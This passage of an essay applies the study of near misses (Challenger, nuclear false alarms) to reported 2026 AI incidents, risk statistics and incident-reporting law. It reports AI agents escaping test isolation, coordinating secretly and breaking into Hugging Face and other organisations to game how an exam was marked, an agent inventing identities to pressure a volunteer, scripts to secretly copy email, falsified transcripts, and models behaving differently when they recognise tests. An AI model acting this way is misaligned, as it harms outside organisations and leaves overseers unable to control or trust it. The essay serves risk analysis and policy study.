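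The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, criticized how NASA had interpreted the damage. Because gas had eaten only a third of the way through one ring, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not crack at all. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong", he wrote. This objection is stronger than his comparison with Russian roulette, where the player knows the odds. The damage showed that NASA did not understand how the joint worked, so nobody could predict how far the next ring would burn.

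Feynman also reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights could not justify the managers' figure, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of loss after such a record is about 12% per flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The NASA paper *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* notes that when a record shows only whether each launch succeeded, a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one that has had a single unusual failure.

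In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that staff had mostly followed procedure. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had broken the rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, each time staff found damage, they analysed it, explained why the joint had still worked and formally accepted the risk. The next flight then seemed normal if its damage fell within what they had already accepted, and when it was worse, they accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

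The process she describes is slower than anything in the experiments and involved a great deal of calculation, so a change in how people felt doesn't fully explain NASA's mistake. A feeling of safety may have made each new calculation easier to accept, but the paperwork also preserved the conclusion for people who had never examined a damaged ring.

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the same damage, including Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who warned in a memo six months before the accident that the joint could cause a catastrophe. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, he saw vulnerable near misses where his managers saw resilient ones. He did not have the authority to stop a launch.

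### When feeling safer is reasonable

These studies make complacency after nuclear near misses plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Few if any of the participants had worked with nuclear weapons. Apart from the student payoffs, most choices were hypothetical, and people may prepare more carefully when their own house is in danger. Dillon and Tinsley also worked on nearly all the experiments, so independent teams have tested the effect much less than the number of papers suggests. Another team ran the Dorian survey and found a weaker effect.

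A deeper problem is that the experimenters decide how much luck was involved. Tinsley and colleagues count only "chance-dependent good outcomes" as near misses and exclude cases where last-minute heroic efforts averted a crisis. Because the researchers wrote the luck into the story, anyone who takes credit for good luck in such an experiment has made a mistake.

Historians of nuclear weapons have no such certainty. The officers who dismissed the 1979 alarm at NORAD had good reason to trust their radars and satellites a little more afterwards, at least on a calm night. Petrov's case arguably falls outside the definition, since he reasoned his way to the right answer. A person who feels safer because a barrier held may have understood the event correctly. The mistake is to feel equally safe when the barrier was never tested or worked only because of something that might not happen again.

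The cautious response to a hurricane is also easy to identify. The experiments measured whether people took precautions, but they did not test choices such as whether to keep nuclear weapons on high alert, where protecting against one danger increases another.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to describe a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley and colleagues found that this counters the usual complacency and encourages people to protect themselves. But according to an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health and safety specialists, people who learn of a near miss described this way take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. The wording therefore seems to remove the false comfort without making people more careful than they would otherwise be.

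A warning that only repeats the probability may not be enough. Dillon notes that people with different experiences respond differently to the same facts about costs and odds, so she recommends adding information about the harm the event could have caused. In the 2015 study, she and Tinsley tested whether risk messages could offset the effect of a near miss.

Some messages are meant to calm people instead. CREATE's *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, a summary of the Georgetown team's research on terrorism, describes a "risk inoculation" message that accompanied news of an attack. People who received only the news were more likely to postpone plans to attend a public event and felt less able to cope with terrorism. The researchers think the message encouraged analytical thought, though they were still testing that explanation. Participants largely discounted the role of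 luck in near misses, so a message that prevents panic may not reduce complacency.

Leaders can also affect whether anyone notices a near miss. Peter Madsen and colleagues studied faults during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. According to Design World, NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real missions, but leaders did not choose their priorities at random. They may have stressed safety most on missions where staff were already looking harder for faults.

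Dillon and Tinsley's first study suggests holding managers to account for near misses as well as failures. That could backfire if it means punishment, since people who fear for their careers can stop reporting. A safer version would examine managers' decisions before the outcome is known, and again after successful missions.

Any of these remedies can mislead if the incident is described wrongly. Calling every incident an almost-disaster would exaggerate those in which several independent barriers remained, and officers who knew the equipment would soon stop believing the label. A more useful account of the Goldsboro crash would mention both the switch that worked and the one damaged on impact. Engineers can acknowledge that a switch worked once and still decide to replace it.

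## What the reasoning implies for advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI, like the nuclear-armed states, have a record without catastrophe and a growing list of incidents that alarm some specialists. What the record shows depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. No advanced AI model is known to have done that much harm.

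Measured in years, this record is almost worthless as evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models popular, in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper limit on the annual probability of one at 53%, by the equation behind the rule of three. But people use these models constantly, so a developer may prefer to count uses instead of years.

### A million uses without disaster

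Suppose people have used a model a million times without a disaster. The 95% upper limit on the probability of disaster is then about 3 per million uses. If people go on to use the model a billion times a year, that limit permits

1,000,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 3,000 disasters a year

or about eight a day. The true number could be zero, but a million clean uses, which sounds like a very thorough test, can't rule out eight disasters a day.

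A record with no disasters is consistent with up to three in the next period of equal length, if use stays constant. A billion uses without a disaster in one year are therefore consistent with up to three disasters the next year, or thirty if use grows tenfold. To lower the limit to one disaster per billion uses, a developer would need three billion uses without a disaster.

Real tests are much smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of missing all six.

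Extrapolating the same rate to about 43,000 break-ins in a billion uses would be unfair to Anthropic. In the tests, the models were told to hack something and ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. The six runs also weren't independent, since four came from the same exercise and all six depended on one mistake about internet access.

### A hazard that changes within months

The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful for nuclear war, even though the same missiles can stay in service for decades. It is even weaker for AI, because within months a developer may replace the model, grant new permissions, such as access to the internet or someone's email, and run far more copies.

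The rate of unsanctioned action varied widely between models in hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI ran the exercises 122 times using seven models as agents, meaning that each worked through the task by itself with software tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, an average rate of 8%. That average describes none of the models well. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs, which is still consistent with a shared rate of up to 7%.

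The set-up can matter even more. In tests after one of its own incidents, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

AISI had given its agents open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

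### When a model recognises a test

A test record is also less useful if models behave differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best of those models, which are now old, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

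Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100,000 of a million clean tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 3 to 30 per million. If it recognises every test, the record gives no upper limit.

A test can overstate how dangerous a model would be in ordinary use, as well as understate it. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that one of its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

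### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exam in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the exam was marked.

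The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. None of this improved their marks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the correct answers but wrongly expected the marking software to check how they had reached them.

It isn't clear what ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate. By then, agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, shut the exam down and announced OpenAI's involvement the next day, ten days after the break-in began.

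The agents had completed the early steps of this accident chain before. In May they started leaving notes for one another and reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the system that carried their messages. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people in charge didn't realise how significant the messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

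Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They look much like NASA's damaged O-rings, because each ended without visible harm and work continued.

OpenAI blames the attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which no court has yet tested, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". None of the three conditions was rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and the agents set up a new way to communicate within days of losing the first. By July another escape of some kind was likely, though nobody could have predicted the exact route into Hugging Face.

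### Anthropic, Medicare and the British tests

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that three models had broken into three organisations. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but this didn't make it stop. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's security software removed it after about an hour. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real.

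The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, six days after finding them, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone had noticed. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything either.

An OpenAI agent also got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The access became known only months later, in September. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* adds that OpenAI's agents entered four Australian government websites in all and wrote files inside the Medicare system. OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed anyone's medical records, which may be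 because the portal held statistics.

In the worst case AISI reported, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm, but it writes that several cases only narrowly avoided harm and depended on human vigilance to do so. It disclosed the incident in August.

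| Incident | Harm | What stopped it | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Servers entered, passwords and private code taken | Unknown; many runs ended early | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's three cases | Data exposed, harmful code run on 15 systems | Registry software in one case, the model itself in another, no known barrier in the third | Up to three months or more |
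| Medicare portal | Non-public files read | Unknown | Months |
| AISI's tests | None found | A volunteer's refusal and a network alarm | A few weeks |

### Harm and closeness

These incidents rank differently by harm than by how close they came to something worse. The break-in at Hugging Face did the most known damage. AISI's case did none, but the code could have reached anyone who used the project if the volunteer had accepted it.

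None of the four is known to have come near the Californian threshold. To say how far away they were, an analyst would need an accident chain. One possible chain, for a disaster that agents cause without anyone intending it, has five steps:

1. An agent goes beyond its task.
2. It gets out of the environment meant to contain it.
3. It gains control of systems that many people depend on.
4. It does severe damage before anyone stops it.
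5. People can't repair the damage in time.

The agents at Hugging Face completed the first two steps and arguably began the third. The published accounts don't show them reaching the fourth. A developer can now estimate the chance of the early steps, if only under test conditions, but has no record for estimating the later ones. Hellman knew what the last step in his model of nuclear war would look like, but he had the same difficulty.

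The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. His claim may be true, but it concerns the third step, which the agents' behaviour on a hacking exam does little to test. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last, though whether it is the last depends on models that did not exist in July.

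METR wants future investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Historians ask the same question about the submarine B-59.

### Incidents since the summer

OpenAI strengthened its test environment after July, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents got out again in September because the improvements weren't sufficient.

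On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency announced that agents from several AI companies had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and tests. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read personal data and confidential records. None of the organisations had noticed, and the agency learned of it only because the AI companies disclosed it.

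California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Eighty losses of control without a catastrophe are consistent with an escalation probability as high as about 4%, which would mean about three catastrophes in the next eighty. The losses of control may also have differed from one another as much as a dismissed alarm at NORAD differs from a hydrogen bomb falling on North Carolina.

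Two days after the suit, OpenAI disclosed a clearer example of a near miss. One of its agents had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized person. The agent never ran the scripts, so no email leaked. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation, but isn't sure.

In December an autonomous agent tried to obtain cloud passwords from the AI search company Perplexity, which blocked it. Related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a criminal sent the agent, this was misuse and belongs to a different accident chain from the escapes at OpenAI.

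The number of reports does not clearly show whether the danger is growing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The announcements by Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic came during the more recent month and probably made people more willing to report what they saw.

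### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way for developers to learn about a rare failure before it occurs somewhere in a billion uses.

A chatbot can answer the same question safely 98 times and dangerously twice. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour that question's elicitation probability. They estimate it by asking the question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. A test that asks each question once and counts dangerous answers loses most of this information.

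Suppose a developer tests a model by asking it 1,000 questions once each. One question has a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the rest have practically none. The developer will see no dangerous answers 98% of the time. But if users ask a million similar questions, about 1,000 will be of the risky kind, and about 20 of the answers will be dangerous.

Jones and colleagues look at the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The highest value tends to rise regularly as the number of questions grows, so they fit a curve to these values and extend it to many more questions. They found that this method could predict several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. It resembles precursor scoring at nuclear power stations, since it gives each question a score even when nothing went wrong.

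A forecast that extends a test of 1,000 questions by a factor of 1,000 reaches a million questions, which is still only a thousandth of a billion. The forecast also assumes users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did, so it can fail if people use the model for something new or try to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Someone also has to specify that behaviour in advance.

The method would probably not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because each agent's behaviour depended on what others had written, so the risk could not be attributed to any single question. A developer could instead treat a group of agents as one trial, but each trial would be very expensive, and a few dozen would provide little evidence about rare outcomes.

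### Who has to report a near miss

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak points out that public lists of AI incidents rely on the media, which mostly report harm after it has happened. He proposes a system like aviation's, where pilots and mechanics can report near misses voluntarily, confidentially and without punishment. Investigators can then learn how people prevented accidents.

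The current lists have the weakness he describes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs an automated monitor that sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Its entry on the Claude break-ins is *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). At least two of the victims had noticed nothing, so the monitor might have found nothing if Anthropic had not announced the break-ins.

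Legal duties to report mostly apply only after serious harm. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the law sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

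California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face case qualifies, and it would be even harder to argue that the email scripts that never ran do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

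Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference to most of the delays in 2026. A deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, and Anthropic needed only six days after that. The incidents went unnoticed for months because nobody was looking for them. Requiring developers to search old test records regularly would probably have exposed the April break-in sooner than any reporting deadline.

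OpenAI has started to publish more without a specific legal order. In September it disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new framework for such reports, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for staff to raise safety problems.

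A company's voluntary disclosures can be used against it in court. California drew on OpenAI's own reports when it sued, and other companies may conclude that it's safer to say less. METR's investigators admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of the wording of their report, though they stand by its conclusions. American aviation protects people who promptly report a mistake, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could likewise protect a company that reports unused email scripts and still hold it responsible for breaking into another company's servers.

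### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some researchers think comparing AI with nuclear weapons misleads more than it helps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread slowly through many industries and think people can keep it under control with fairly ordinary methods. They oppose policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, and prefer policies that help society withstand failures.

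The two technologies differ in ways that affect the statistics. Nuclear warheads are built to destroy, and everyone agrees on what happens if one explodes over a city. AI models do mostly harmless work, and experts disagree about whether and how they could cause a catastrophe. The five-step chain above is one guess among many. Someone worried about engineered diseases, or about a government relying on a model's bad advice in a crisis, would write a different chain, and the break-in at Hugging Face would not be a precursor in either case.

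In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that published probabilities of human extinction through AI are little more than guesses, because there are no similar past events or accepted theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics.

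Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, about the same as Hellman's figure for nuclear war. Hellman could at least cite the Cuban missile crisis and decades of false alarms as evidence. The four years since ChatGPT's release can't test Hubinger's figure, because a 1% annual risk would still leave about a 96% chance of getting through them safely.

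The sceptics' most hopeful argument is that ordinary failures will teach developers enough to prevent worse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the old worry that an AI told to make paperclips might take over the world to make more of them. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would first cause trouble in much smaller jobs, and nobody would then trust it with anything important.

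The events of 2026 give this argument some support. The known harm was limited, companies stopped tests and changed their methods, and several laboratories found problems because another had disclosed its own. Many of the weaknesses were also ordinary. In India the agents used passwords that organisations had left exposed, and AISI still recommends standard security as the best defence.

But learning from small failures works only if the repairs hold. OpenAI repaired its system in early July, and the agents were communicating again within days. It made larger repairs after the break-in, but agents escaped again in September. Sceptics can fairly answer that the September escape did no known damage on the scale of July's, but a repaired system that fails again is little evidence that people are learning faster than the models are improving. It would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view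 if later incidents stopped at earlier steps of the chain, and strong evidence against it if the agents kept getting further.

### Failures that can be run again

An AI developer can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one thing at a time, whereas historians cannot rerun October 1962 with a calmer captain or a clear stairway to see how often B-59 fires its torpedo. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured came from repeated tests of this kind, and it is much firmer evidence about one safeguard than anyone has about Arkhipov.

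The records are also better than the conflicting recollections of B-59. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, although it estimates that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, far too little time to read everything, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

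Reruns also have limits. A model may recognise the repeated situation as a test, and a later version may have been trained on accounts of the original incident. An attack that grew out of thousands of messages between agents may never unfold the same way twice, so researchers would have to repeat the whole episode many times to learn how often the attack goes further than it did originally.

Reruns are most useful for the early steps, which depend only on the agent and its environment. Later steps also depend on people outside the laboratory, such as a volunteer who checks code or hospital staff who have to keep working without their computers. Researchers could hold exercises with these people, though the exercises would have the same weakness as war games.
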